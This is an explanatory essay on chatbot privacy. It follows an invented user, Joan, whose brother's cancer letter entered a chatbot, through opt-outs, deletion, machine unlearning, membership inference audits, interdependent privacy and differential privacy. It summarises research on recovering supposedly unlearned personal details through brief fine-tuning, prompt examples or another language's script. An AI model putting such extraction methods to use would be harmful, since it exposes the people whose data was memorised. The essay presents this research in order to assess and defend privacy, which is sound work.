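Whether someone checks the output before trusting it also matters. A stranger can test an email address by writing to it, but can't check a diagnosis that way. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had combined two memorized texts into one article, which described a real murder but blamed a man who had been the victim of a different attack. A reader who trusted the article would wrongly believe that he had committed the murder.

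A relative, an employer or a former partner could often judge whether an answer about Denis fits, but even they could be fooled, because a chatbot may respond to a leading question by making up an illness he never had.

Joan's risk is close to the typical user's if she pasted the letter only once. It would rise if she went back to the chatbot throughout her treatment and named her brother and her clinic each time, and the risk from people who know the family would rise most.

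## What happens when a user withdraws

Suppose a friend tells Joan about the training setting, and she decides she no longer wants the clinic's letter used. Her consent is revocable only if withdrawing it has an effect. She can turn training off, delete the conversation, delete her account, or object under data protection law.

### Four ways to withdraw

Turning training off does not erase anything. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Joan's letter is in an old one, which stays in her history, and OpenAI could train on it next month without breaking its word. Google's switch also covers only future chats, and Google says its activity settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

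Microsoft (2025) told Copilot users that opting out would exclude their "past, present, and future conversations" from training, and that the change would reach all its systems within 30 days. Its current help page mentions only future conversations. The older wording suggests that excluding stored conversations is feasible. Anthropic still promises to do so, though training runs already under way continue to use the data they have.

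Deleting the conversation does more. In ChatGPT, the chat disappears from Joan's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. But according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the deadline does not apply if the company has already de-identified the chat and detached it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Providers de-identify chats to prepare them for training, so deletion may miss the copy most likely to reach a model. Google likewise keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer connected to an account. Files can also remain after a chat is deleted, so if Joan had uploaded a photo of the letter and ChatGPT had saved it to her library, she would have to delete it there too.

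Anthropic promises to keep deleted chats out of future training. To do so, it must either be able to trace a deleted chat to its de-identified copy or check for deletions before it makes the copy. Anthropic does not explain on its help page which method it uses.

Lawsuits can delay deletion further. The court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats stopped applying to new ones on 26 September 2025. In an October 2025 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that it would still store some user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could open it. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that someone in the United States deleted that June, though it is not allowed to train on it.

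If Joan deletes her account, OpenAI erases her data within 30 days, except for a limited set that the law requires or permits it to keep. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* repeats the exception for de-identified chats. Deleting the account therefore does little more to limit training on her data than deleting every chat in it would, and she loses the service. If she later opened a new account, training would be on again by default.

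Objecting under data protection law runs into the same problem, although it sounds stronger. Google accepts objections through its help centre or from a menu under any Gemini reply. Anthropic's page on such requests mainly covers personal data from sources such as public websites, and directs Claude users to their privacy setting. Anthropic says there that it does not link training data to individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data. It also invites people to report a reply in which Claude reveals something about them, with screenshots and the prompt. Such a report could help Joan only after the model had repeated her letter to somebody and she had found out.

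Joan's best option is to turn off training and delete the chat right away. She cannot tell whether the provider has already made a training copy.

### Why a model cannot give a conversation back

None of these steps changes a model that has already learned from the letter. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which follows roughly this rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient(batch, old weights)

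The batch is the small set of texts used in one training step, and the gradient is the direction in which the model's errors on them would grow fastest. If the provider had saved the shift in the weights from the step that included Joan's letter, it could subtract that shift later. But the shift also reflects the other texts in the batch. More importantly, every later step started from weights that already included it. Without her letter, all of those steps would have been slightly different, and subtracting one shift does not correct them.

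The only sure way to remove the letter's influence is to retrain the model from scratch on everything else. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, treat a model retrained this way as the ideal result but call the retraining computationally infeasible. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips weeks or months, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would receive more withdrawals before the first retraining finished. Yet more than a third of the participants in Malki and colleagues' survey expected an opt-out to remove what the model had learned.

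Providers regularly replace their models anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out in February 2025 and was gone from Anthropic's app by late November. If Joan's letter is no longer in the source data when the provider assembles the next training set, the next model can be trained without it. Her withdrawal then takes effect after a delay, perhaps of several months, at no extra cost to the provider.

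Whether a withdrawn user's conversations still influence the next model depends on how the provider builds it. Developers often make a new version by training an existing model further, so the new version inherits whatever the old weights held. They may also train a new model on text that an older one wrote. Users usually cannot tell which method a provider has used. If the provider has published the weights, the old model also stays in circulation indefinitely.

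A provider could reasonably argue that people can consent to things they cannot undo. Someone who gives a newspaper interview cannot recall the printed copies, and her consent is still valid, but she knew this when she agreed. A user who thinks that opting out removes the effect of past conversations from a trained model has agreed to something less permanent than what the provider is doing.

### Making a trained model forget

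Unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of retraining without the cost. The developer first collects the text that the model should forget, called the forget set, and a sample of other text, called the retain set. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it is learning. For the forget set, the developer instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss, until the model no longer gives "Hartley" a high probability after "my brother Denis". This method is called gradient ascent.

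Gradient ascent can ruin a model if the developer does nothing else. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report that it cut three models' scores for general ability from between 0.55 and 0.62 to zero. The score combines nine measures in such a way that failing one completely brings the total to zero, but a chatbot that failed any of them would be of little use. Developers therefore usually train the model on the retain set at the same time, and look for weights that minimize

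λ × loss(retain set) − loss(forget set)

where λ sets how much weight the other abilities get. Some methods instead teach the model to answer "I don't know", or disrupt the internal signals that the unwanted text produces.

All these methods need the text the model should forget. If the provider has erased Joan's letter, as she asked, it has nothing to put in the forget set. The provider would have to run the unlearning before deleting the letter, or ask her to send it again.

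Researchers often test unlearning with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train one model on all the authors and make it forget some of them, then train a second model without those authors. Unlearning passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between the two models' responses to questions about the forgotten authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) calls this resemblance forget quality. It also measures privacy leakage and model utility, which is how well the model still does everything else. The privacy measure uses membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data.

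*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that tests on randomly chosen records underestimate what a model still leaks after unlearning, because memorization varies so much between records. A user who asks a provider to forget her wants to know whether the model still leaks her own record, and these tests may not reveal that.

### Whether forgotten material comes back

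Chen and colleagues tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They trained a small open model on the emails and some news articles, then applied each method to a fifth of the details. They tried to recover those details by asking directly, by adding example answers to the prompt, and by briefly training the model on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details they recovered.

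| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | Further training on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| After NPO, a more controlled variant | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| After RMU, which alters internal signals | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

The bottom row shows how much a model can get by guessing. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model seemed to have forgotten almost everything, but a little more training brought most of it back. The gradient ascent and RMU models got ten passes through the 50 examples and the others got three, so the NPO row gives the fairer comparison. RMU came close to the model that had never seen the emails, but its score on questions about the news fell from 27.4 to 8.4. Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed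 the model's final layers and left traces in the earlier ones.

The right-hand column matters mainly where outsiders can train the model further. If outsiders can only ask it questions, a fall from 14.5 percent to 0.5 percent is a real improvement. But the provider may also keep training the model after unlearning.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that harmless further training can undo unlearning. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on other questions. Questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs did little to bring back their names. Questions that asked for different authors' names in the same wording brought them back much more readily, sometimes after only a few updates, so the form of the sentence mattered more than its subject. If the effect carries over to real data, training on other patients'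 letters from the same clinic could revive what the model had learned from Joan's. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the material to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning it.

Other unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that had forgotten facts about five topics. The researchers retrained it on two of the topics and tested it on the other three. It answered three of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and nine after 1,000. A method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also resisted retraining better than earlier ones. It changes the less prominent parts of the model's internal signals, which further training is less likely to restore. Neither result concerned private details from users' conversations.

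Asking a question in another language can be enough to get around unlearning. Lizzo and Heck made a model unlearn invented facts in English. It passed the test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. They recommend testing with paraphrases, translations and deliberate attacks as well as the original questions, but accept that even this "cannot certify deletion". Unlearning can therefore lower the chance that a model reveals Joan's letter before the provider replaces the model, but the provider could not honestly tell her that the letter was gone.

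### Whether a user can check

Joan might also want to know whether her provider has respected her opt-out, and membership inference seems to offer a way to find out. A model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on, so a tester can compare the probability it gives the letter with those from similar models that weren't trained on it. The tester chooses a cut-off that allows, say, one false alarm in a hundred.

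Joan sees only a chatbot's replies, not the probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this situation. It gives the model the start of a text, collects many continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. On Wikipedia passages, the test scored up to 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o. Wikipedia articles probably appear in training data many times, so a letter that appeared once would be harder to detect. To run the test, Joan would also have to paste part of the letter into the chatbot again.

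User-level inference, or user inference, asks whether any of a person's texts were in the training data, which is closer to what Joan wants to know. The tester doesn't need the texts that the provider may have used, because training on some of a person's writing can make the model better at predicting the rest. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, start by scoring each of the person's other texts:

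score = (log probability under the new model − log probability under the old model) / number of tokens

They then measure how unusual each score is compared with the scores of people known not to have contributed, such as users who joined after the training. They average the results, with a cap so that one odd text cannot decide the outcome, and rank the person against a second group of non-contributors. If two of 59 non-contributors score at least as high, the chance that a non-contributor would get a result this high is at most (1 + 2) / (59 + 1), or 5 percent.

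With a 5 percent cut-off, the test detected 9 to 14 percent of the people and websites whose texts were in the training data. This is better than chance, but the test would miss most broken promises. The researchers used a model with only 125 million parameters and needed its probabilities from before and after training, which a provider would have to supply.

Even a correct positive result would not show that OpenAI had broken its promise to Joan. The promise covers only new conversations, so the company could have trained on what she typed before she opted out. The test cannot distinguish her older texts from her newer ones.

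A test for whether a model was trained on a particular text can mistake another version of that text for the text itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained a model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set the test to allow false alarms 1 percent of the time. When the training data contained another version of an article but not the article itself, the test reported the article as present 99.7 percent of the time. Removing versions that were at least 80 percent alike did not solve the problem. Paraphrases with different wording caused far fewer false alarms, about 10 percent at a setting meant to allow 5 percent.

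If another patient of the same clinic had left the training setting on and pasted in a letter from the same template, the test could come back positive for Joan's letter even though the provider had excluded it from the data. A positive result shows that the model was trained on something very similar. That is useful to a newspaper whose articles circulate in many versions, but it would not prove Joan's complaint.

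An auditor with access to the training sets could test the provider's selection software directly, without anyone reading real users' chats. For example, the auditor could open a few hundred accounts, turn training off in some of them, hold invented conversations in all of them, and later search the training sets for the text. The conversations from the accounts with training left on would show whether the search works. The auditor could repeat the test with deleted chats to find out whether deletion reaches the de-identified copies.

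To answer individual complaints, the provider would need a record of which conversations went into each training set and what each user's setting was at the time. With such a record, OpenAI could have given the mathematician Andreas Thom a definite answer. The record would have to link training data to accounts, which carries the same risks as a record kept for tracing leaks. The provider could reduce those risks by coding the links and giving the key to an outside body.

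Without access to the training sets, an auditor could plant random phrases in accounts with training turned off, then check whether the model assigns them higher probability than random phrases that nobody typed. Liu, Zou and Zhu cite work on random marking of this kind, which can limit the rate of false accusations. Random phrases have no near-duplicates, so a positive result would be strong evidence that the provider had ignored the setting. A negative result would be much weaker evidence that the provider had respected it, because a model may retain nothing from a phrase that appears only once in its training data.

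## People who are affected by someone else's consent

Joan typed her brother Denis's name, age and diagnosis into a chatbot. She can turn training off, delete the chat or close her account, but Denis can do none of these things and probably does not know that she shared his information. Other people's choices can also affect users who have opted out, because what a model learns from people who left training on may also be true of those who turned it off.

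Researchers call this interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of it. Some data, such as a group photo, is about several people. People's traits are also correlated, especially among family and friends. Joan's letter involves both. She named Denis in it. People usually inherit a harmful BRCA2 variant from a parent, so each of her full siblings has about an even chance of carrying it. The letter would reveal something about their genes even if she had never mentioned them.

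### How often chats describe other people

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a collection of chats that users shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. WildChat's curators had already filtered the collection once, but in a sample of 5,000 English conversations, a commercial detector still flagged something as personal in over 70 percent of queries, mostly names of people and organizations.

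Many of the names belonged to characters in stories, so that figure does not show how often users described other real people. When the researchers read conversations themselves, they found private emails and text messages pasted word for word, and a reference letter that gave a student's marks. They tried to count quoted messages automatically but dropped the category because fewer than 70 percent of the labels they checked were correct.

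Later researchers have mostly counted what users reveal about themselves. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) searched public chat collections with software that excluded everyone but the user, to avoid picking up fictional characters. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect more than one person. Only eight of the 123 roles they recorded described people whose information reached an assistant through somebody else's messages or files. The list of privacy incidents in *Position* names only users as victims when a model repeats their chats.

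Two sets of donated ChatGPT histories give a rough estimate of how often users write about family or friends. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 regular users in the United States and Europe. They found personal data in 22 percent of turns (a message and its reply) and report that 12.8 percent of turns included information about family or friends. The second figure is probably a share of the turns with personal data, because the five most common categories alone add up to about 60 percent, well above 22 percent. If so, users described family or friends in 2.8 percent of all turns, or about 70 times in the average participant's history. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, 1.4 percent of messages were about family life and relationships.

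Many of these messages are probably trivial, such as a request for gift ideas for a brother. But neither figure counts colleagues, clients or patients separately, and Denis's cancer might have fallen under health in Zaman and Garimella's categories.

People also enter information they hold because of their work. *WildVis* (2024) describes a user in WildChat, apparently from an immigration service firm, who disclosed sensitive details about clients. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* reports a survey that included 204 students who used these tools. Thirty-seven had entered a patient's name, ID or address at least once, and another 11 thought they might have done so by accident. Nearly half had entered real medical data, anonymized or not. The true figures may be higher, since students may have been reluctant to admit possible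 breaches of confidentiality. A student has no authority to let a chatbot provider train on a patient's details, even if she understands the setting.

### Who could consent for Denis

Joan's case is harder because her family's medical history is partly her own. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her who will have the children, and later tells Charlie. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages from the training data, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. If the developer removes her whole conversation with Bob, Bob's message to Charlie remains. Alice's secret could therefore stay in the training data even if she opted out completely.

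Brown and colleagues conclude that everyone who holds a piece of private information would have to agree before anyone released it, so individual users cannot properly consent to training on text that contains it. They recommend training shared models only on text that people meant to be public, and adapting a model to someone's private messages only if that person alone will use the model.

Joint consent is too strict as a general rule for sharing information. Joan cannot ask about her own risk without mentioning her brother Denis's cancer, and doctors routinely write down relatives' illnesses without asking the relatives. If Denis could veto her question, she would lose advice she needs. This argument justifies letting her ask, but not using Denis's diagnosis for training, since she could ask just as well with training off.

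Joan's agreement does not cover Denis under either account of valid consent. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she can authorize only what is hers to authorize. On Miller and Wertheimer's account, valid consent depends on whether two parties have dealt fairly with each other, and Denis is not one of them. The provider therefore needs some other justification for using what she said about him.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem. Around 2000, a man in Virginia opened a questionnaire that a twin study had sent to his adult daughter and found questions about his own health, including depression. He complained, and federal regulators suspended research at the university, partly because its review board had not considered whether relatives were also research subjects. Under US rules, a person can count as a subject if a study collects identifiable private information about them. A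 review board can waive consent, however, if the risk is minimal and asking everyone is impracticable.

That is a sensible standard for chats. If the provider's filter removes the names from Joan's message, the remaining risk to Denis is tiny, and the provider would have to find out who he is to ask him. If the filter misses his name, the risk is less clearly minimal. The risk would also not be minimal for the head teacher of the island's only school if a colleague typed his story. The people described therefore depend on the provider to assess the risk to them, whereas in research a review board independent of the researchers does this.

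Users could help by leaving out other people's details. Hussain and colleagues cite research by Franz and Benlian showing that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences. A chatbot could therefore point out when a message describes someone else. However, *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) describes a model in which a person may adopt a social app that invades a friend's privacy even when the two care about each other's welfare.

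Software could also look for messages about other people. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on invented scenarios in which someone was about to share information about several people. Six models recognised more than 90 percent of the time that the information belonged to more than one person, but this was true in every scenario, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 percent. A filter would need to identify the other people affected, and seven of the eight models scored below 74 percent on that task.

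### What other users reveal about someone who opted out

The best-known argument about people who refuse consent comes from Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If a few people reveal something private along with many ordinary facts about themselves, an analyst can work out which ordinary facts go with the private one, then use that pattern to infer the private fact about anyone whose ordinary facts are known. In one of their examples, the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up for a baby registry and given their due dates, and learned to predict which other shoppers were pregnant.

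Once enough people have agreed to share their data, one more person's refusal makes almost no difference to what an analyst can infer. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. They cite a study of online social networks in which researchers could infer several attributes of users in general when as few as 20 percent had revealed theirs.

How much one person reveals about another depends on how strongly their traits are correlated. For two normally distributed traits with correlation ρ,

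remaining variance = (1 − ρ²) × original variance

Suppose a company wants to know how much two friends, Ana and Ben, spend on alcohol each month. Its initial estimate for each is £60, with a standard deviation of £20, and their spending correlates at 0.8. If Ana reveals that she spends £100, the company's best estimate for Ben rises to £92 (60 + 0.8 × 40) and the standard deviation falls to £12. The variance drops 64 percent, from 400 to 144, although Ben has disclosed nothing. Most pairs of people are much less alike. Siblings' heights, for example, correlate at about 0.5, so learning one removes only a quarter of the variance in the other. But a company can combine information from many people.

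Economists call such effects data externalities, because a deal between two parties affects a third. Suppose that complete knowledge of either friend's spending is worth £10 to the company. Ana would give up her privacy for £5, while Ben would want £20. The company pays Ana £5 and gains £10 from what it learns about her, plus £6.40 from what it learns about Ben. Ben loses privacy he values at £12.80 and receives nothing. The company is £11.40 better off and Ana is no worse off, but together the three are £1.40 worse off.

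Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues analysed markets like this in *Too Much Data* (2022) and found that externalities also lower the price of data. If Ben valued his privacy at £8 instead of £20, he would sell his data for only £2.88, because Ana's data has already revealed 64 percent of what he could protect. This low price leads people to share too much data, and competition between platforms does not solve the problem. In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (2019), Jay Pil Choi, Doh-Shin Jeon and Byung-Cheol Kim model users who know exactly what they are agreeing to and still give up more privacy than is good for them as a group. Better notices would not change this, because each user weighs only the effect on herself.

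Chatbot providers do not usually pay for conversations, but a user who thinks others have already revealed most of what there is to know has less reason to look for the opt-out. Still, the economic models fit advertising better than chatbot training, because an advertiser wants to estimate something about Ben in particular and a provider training a general model usually does not. Anyone using that general model to infer something about Ben would also need some facts about him.

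Models can also make such inferences without learning from chats. Zaman and Garimella tested an open model that had presumably never seen the donated histories. For the typical user, it settled on the right gender and country after reading the first 5 percent of the history. It seems to have relied on broad associations from its training, such as linking fluent English with the United States. When it guessed a country outside the four in the study, it named the United States or Britain 91 percent of the time. Training on conversations might make such guesses more accurate, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

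Externalities can also benefit people who opt out, as a provider could fairly argue. If training on other frightened sisters' questions helps a model explain BRCA2 more clearly, Joan benefits even if she has turned training off.

### When a general pattern wrongs someone

Medical research depends on learning about everyone from the people who take part. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking, and about 40,000 replied. Deaths among them over the following years helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. That finding also applies to smokers who never answered, and some of them now pay more for life insurance because of it. Hardly anyone thinks Doll and Hill needed those smokers' permission. The researchers used no information about them and would have reached the same conclusion whatever any one of them had decided.

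Nobody who opted out is wronged when a model learns from consenting users how people tend to misread a genetic report. If this did wrong them, any one person could forbid everyone else to contribute to knowledge about people in general. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument therefore shows that refusing gives less protection than people may expect, but not that training on willing users' chats violates the consent of the unwilling.

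A company can wrong someone by using a pattern to uncover something she has kept private, especially if it then acts against her interests. Target's shoppers had not told the company they were pregnant, and their complaint about its prediction would be just as strong if every customer on the baby registry had given valid consent. Joan's training setting would be equally irrelevant if an insurer used a chatbot to guess from her emails that she carried a BRCA2 variant. Barocas and Nissenbaum would judge such practices by the purposes and norms of the context, which means rules about what companies may infer and how they may use those inferences.

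Individuals can do little to prevent these inferences. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans which of eight personal attributes, such as age, income and occupation, a language model could infer from short passages. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When told the attribute and asked to rewrite the passage to hide it, they succeeded 28 percent of the time.

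General findings about a small group can also wrong its members. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and their university later paid $700,000 to settle the dispute. The research exceeded the donors' consent, and because the tribe is small, the findings also reflected on members who had never given blood. A finding about smokers does not reflect on any particular smoker in this way. A model that learned something embarrassing about the few speakers of a small language, or the few patients with a rare disease, could do similar harm.

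A provider that retains facts about Denis cannot rely on the comparison with medical research. "Joan Hartley's brother had prostate cancer at 51" is about one man, and the model could not have learned it from other people's conversations.

### When opting out exposes others

One person's refusal might also affect the privacy of people who stay in the training data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported evidence of this in image classifiers. They removed the training pictures that a membership inference test could detect most easily and retrained the models. Other pictures that had been safe then became easy to detect. Models tend to memorize unusual examples, and once the most unusual are gone, others take their place. Carlini and colleagues warned that deleting one person's data on request could therefore reduce the privacy of others.

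Other users opting out is unlikely to matter for most conversations. If 1,000 users ask similar questions about BRCA2 and 7 percent opt out, the rate in Malki and colleagues' survey, about 930 similar conversations remain. It could matter for rare subjects. If only three people discuss a particular disease and two opt out, the third person's conversation is the only one about that disease left in the training data.

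The experiment also differed from an ordinary opt-out because the researchers deliberately removed the most exposed examples. A provider that filters out its most sensitive chats comes closer to this than users who opt out. Carlini and colleagues used datasets far smaller than a chatbot's training data, and their test did not recover the pictures themselves. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on chatbot conversations.

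Even if removing some users' conversations substantially exposed other people, that would not justify refusing anyone's opt-out, since no user is obliged to protect strangers by sharing her conversations. Providers would, however, have reason to measure memorization after removing conversations from the training set, because a test on the full set could miss the people whom the removals exposed.

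## Safeguards that do not depend on the user's choice

A provider could protect users who have no training setting, or have never looked at theirs, through the way it trains its models. Some methods limit what a model can learn from any one person, and others let a company learn from conversations without training on their text. A provider that used these methods well might say that it no longer needed to ask for consent.

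### Differential privacy

A filter protects Joan only if it recognises what is private. Differential privacy avoids that problem by limiting how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in only one record. A training method A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

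Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Suppose D contains Joan's conversation, D′ leaves it out, and S is the set of all models that would reproduce a passage of the clinic's letter. If ε (epsilon) is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4. A model trained without the letter might have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the passage by luck. For a model trained with it, the chance could be at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ (delta).

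Epsilon also limits what anyone can learn from the model about whether the provider used a user's conversation. With an epsilon of 2, and ignoring delta, someone who starts out 50 percent sure that it did can become at most about 88 percent sure. Someone who starts at 1 percent can reach at most about 7 percent. Real attacks may fall well short of these limits. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a membership inference test on models with epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, and it did about as well as guessing.

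Delta allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. A method that published the chats of one randomly chosen user in a million would satisfy the definition with a delta of one in a million. Developers therefore usually set delta well below one divided by the number of people, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, including attacks not yet invented, as long as they don't go back to the original data. But it weakens each time the provider uses the same data again. If a provider trained three models on Joan's conversation, each with an epsilon of 2, the total epsilon would be 6.

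### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns at each step. In ordinary training, an unusual message can push the weights much harder than a typical one. The private version calculates each example's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit, C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.4 stays the same. The developer then adds random noise to the total:

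update direction = (sum of the clipped gradients + noise) / number of examples

Clipping limits each example's contribution to at most C, so the developer knows how much noise will hide any one example. The noise mostly hides a detail that appears in only one example, but patterns shared by many examples add up enough to stand out.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion. Each training step used about 518,000 text sequences, and the noise added to each weight's total was typically about 0.6 times the most that any one sequence could contribute.

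### Protecting a conversation or a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Joan's conversation of about 600 tokens would fit in one sequence, but her other conversations would be in different ones. For a person with several records, Chua and colleagues' simple rule is to multiply epsilon by the number of records. The table applies this rule, with an epsilon of 2 per conversation, to an observer trying to find out whether the provider trained on a user's chats. The table ignores delta and assumes the observer starts with even odds.

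| Conversations from one user | Epsilon for the user | Highest certainty an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 200 | No meaningful limit |

Delta grows too, and with 100 conversations it passes 1, so the inequality no longer guarantees any privacy. Tighter calculations exist for training with clipping and noise, so the table somewhat overstates the loss. But a provider could still advertise an epsilon of 2 while its most frequent users, who have told it the most, have very little formal protection.

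The provider can instead protect all of a user's conversations together. At each training step it picks a batch of users, averages the gradients from several of each person's conversations, and clips each person's average. Someone with 100 conversations then has no more influence than someone with one. Chua and colleagues tested guarantees of this kind on the Enron emails, protecting each sender as one user. The typical sender had written two of the emails and the busiest 5,049. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With at most ten emails per sender, a small model had a perplexity of 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 with an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 with an epsilon of 1.

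Large providers should be able to protect each user with less loss of accuracy, because it takes less noise to hide one person in a larger group. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun et al., 2021) proves for several learning problems that the error added by protecting whole users is inversely proportional to the number of users. This error also falls as each user contributes more data, but more slowly.

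Even a guarantee for each user does not fully protect Denis. If his mother, his wife and Joan all asked a chatbot about his cancer, three users' records would contain it, and by the simple rule his epsilon would be three times theirs.

### What it costs

Sinha and colleagues checked about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11 on a test of general knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40 and a version of GPT-2 scored 6.

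Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, including VaultGemma, on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. The table shows the share of details recovered from one of the models, LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Times in the training data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (epsilon 5) |
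|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4% | Near 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 64.4% | Near 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0 |

Clipping alone only delayed the problem, since this model still leaked every detail that had appeared 50 times. With noise added, none of the 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded. This result was better than the formal guarantee, because the epsilon of 5 applied to each training example and the guarantee for a detail with 50 copies was far weaker.

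The privately trained models were also much less accurate. In a task with three possible answers, judging whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 percent, and VaultGemma's fell from 54 to 32 percent, no better than guessing. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every version. Private training often needs different settings, so a developer who tuned them might lose less accuracy.

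VaultGemma's results show that privacy protection in pre-training doesn't cover data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced 46 percent of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. A provider that uses conversations in post-training would have to protect them at that stage.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, Wikipedia supported 32.9 percent of the model's claims before fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8, the figure was 31.6 percent, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful. Privately trained models learned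 a fact only if it recurred several times, and they often made something up instead of leaving a gap. If private training made a chatbot worse at explaining BRCA2, Joan could lose more from its mistakes than from the small risk of a leak.

Providers could avoid some of this by training normally on public text and using differential privacy only for conversations. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned. A provider that wants conversations mainly to teach the model what makes an explanation clear may not need it to learn rare facts from them.

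According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, the company has used differential privacy to fine-tune models larger than VaultGemma, with several billion parameters, on thousands of machines. But no large provider appears to have announced that it trains its chatbot on users' conversations with differential privacy. OpenAI filters conversations, unlinks them from accounts, and trains its models not to repeat their training data or reveal private information, according to its *privacy designed with intelligence*. These measures probably help, but none sets a limit on what a model can retain.

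### Removing copies and combining models

A cheaper step is deduplication, in which the developer removes repeated text before training. It works because models are more likely to reproduce details they have seen repeatedly. Noor and colleagues found that another of their models, Gemma-2, reproduced none of 50 details that had appeared once, but 90 percent of the same details when they appeared ten times. Deduplication would help if several patients pasted in the same clinic's standard letter, but it would do little for a user who mentions her address in 50 different conversations, because no two of those conversations are copies. To protect her, the provider would have to look for repeated details as well as repeated text, or limit how many conversations it takes from each person.

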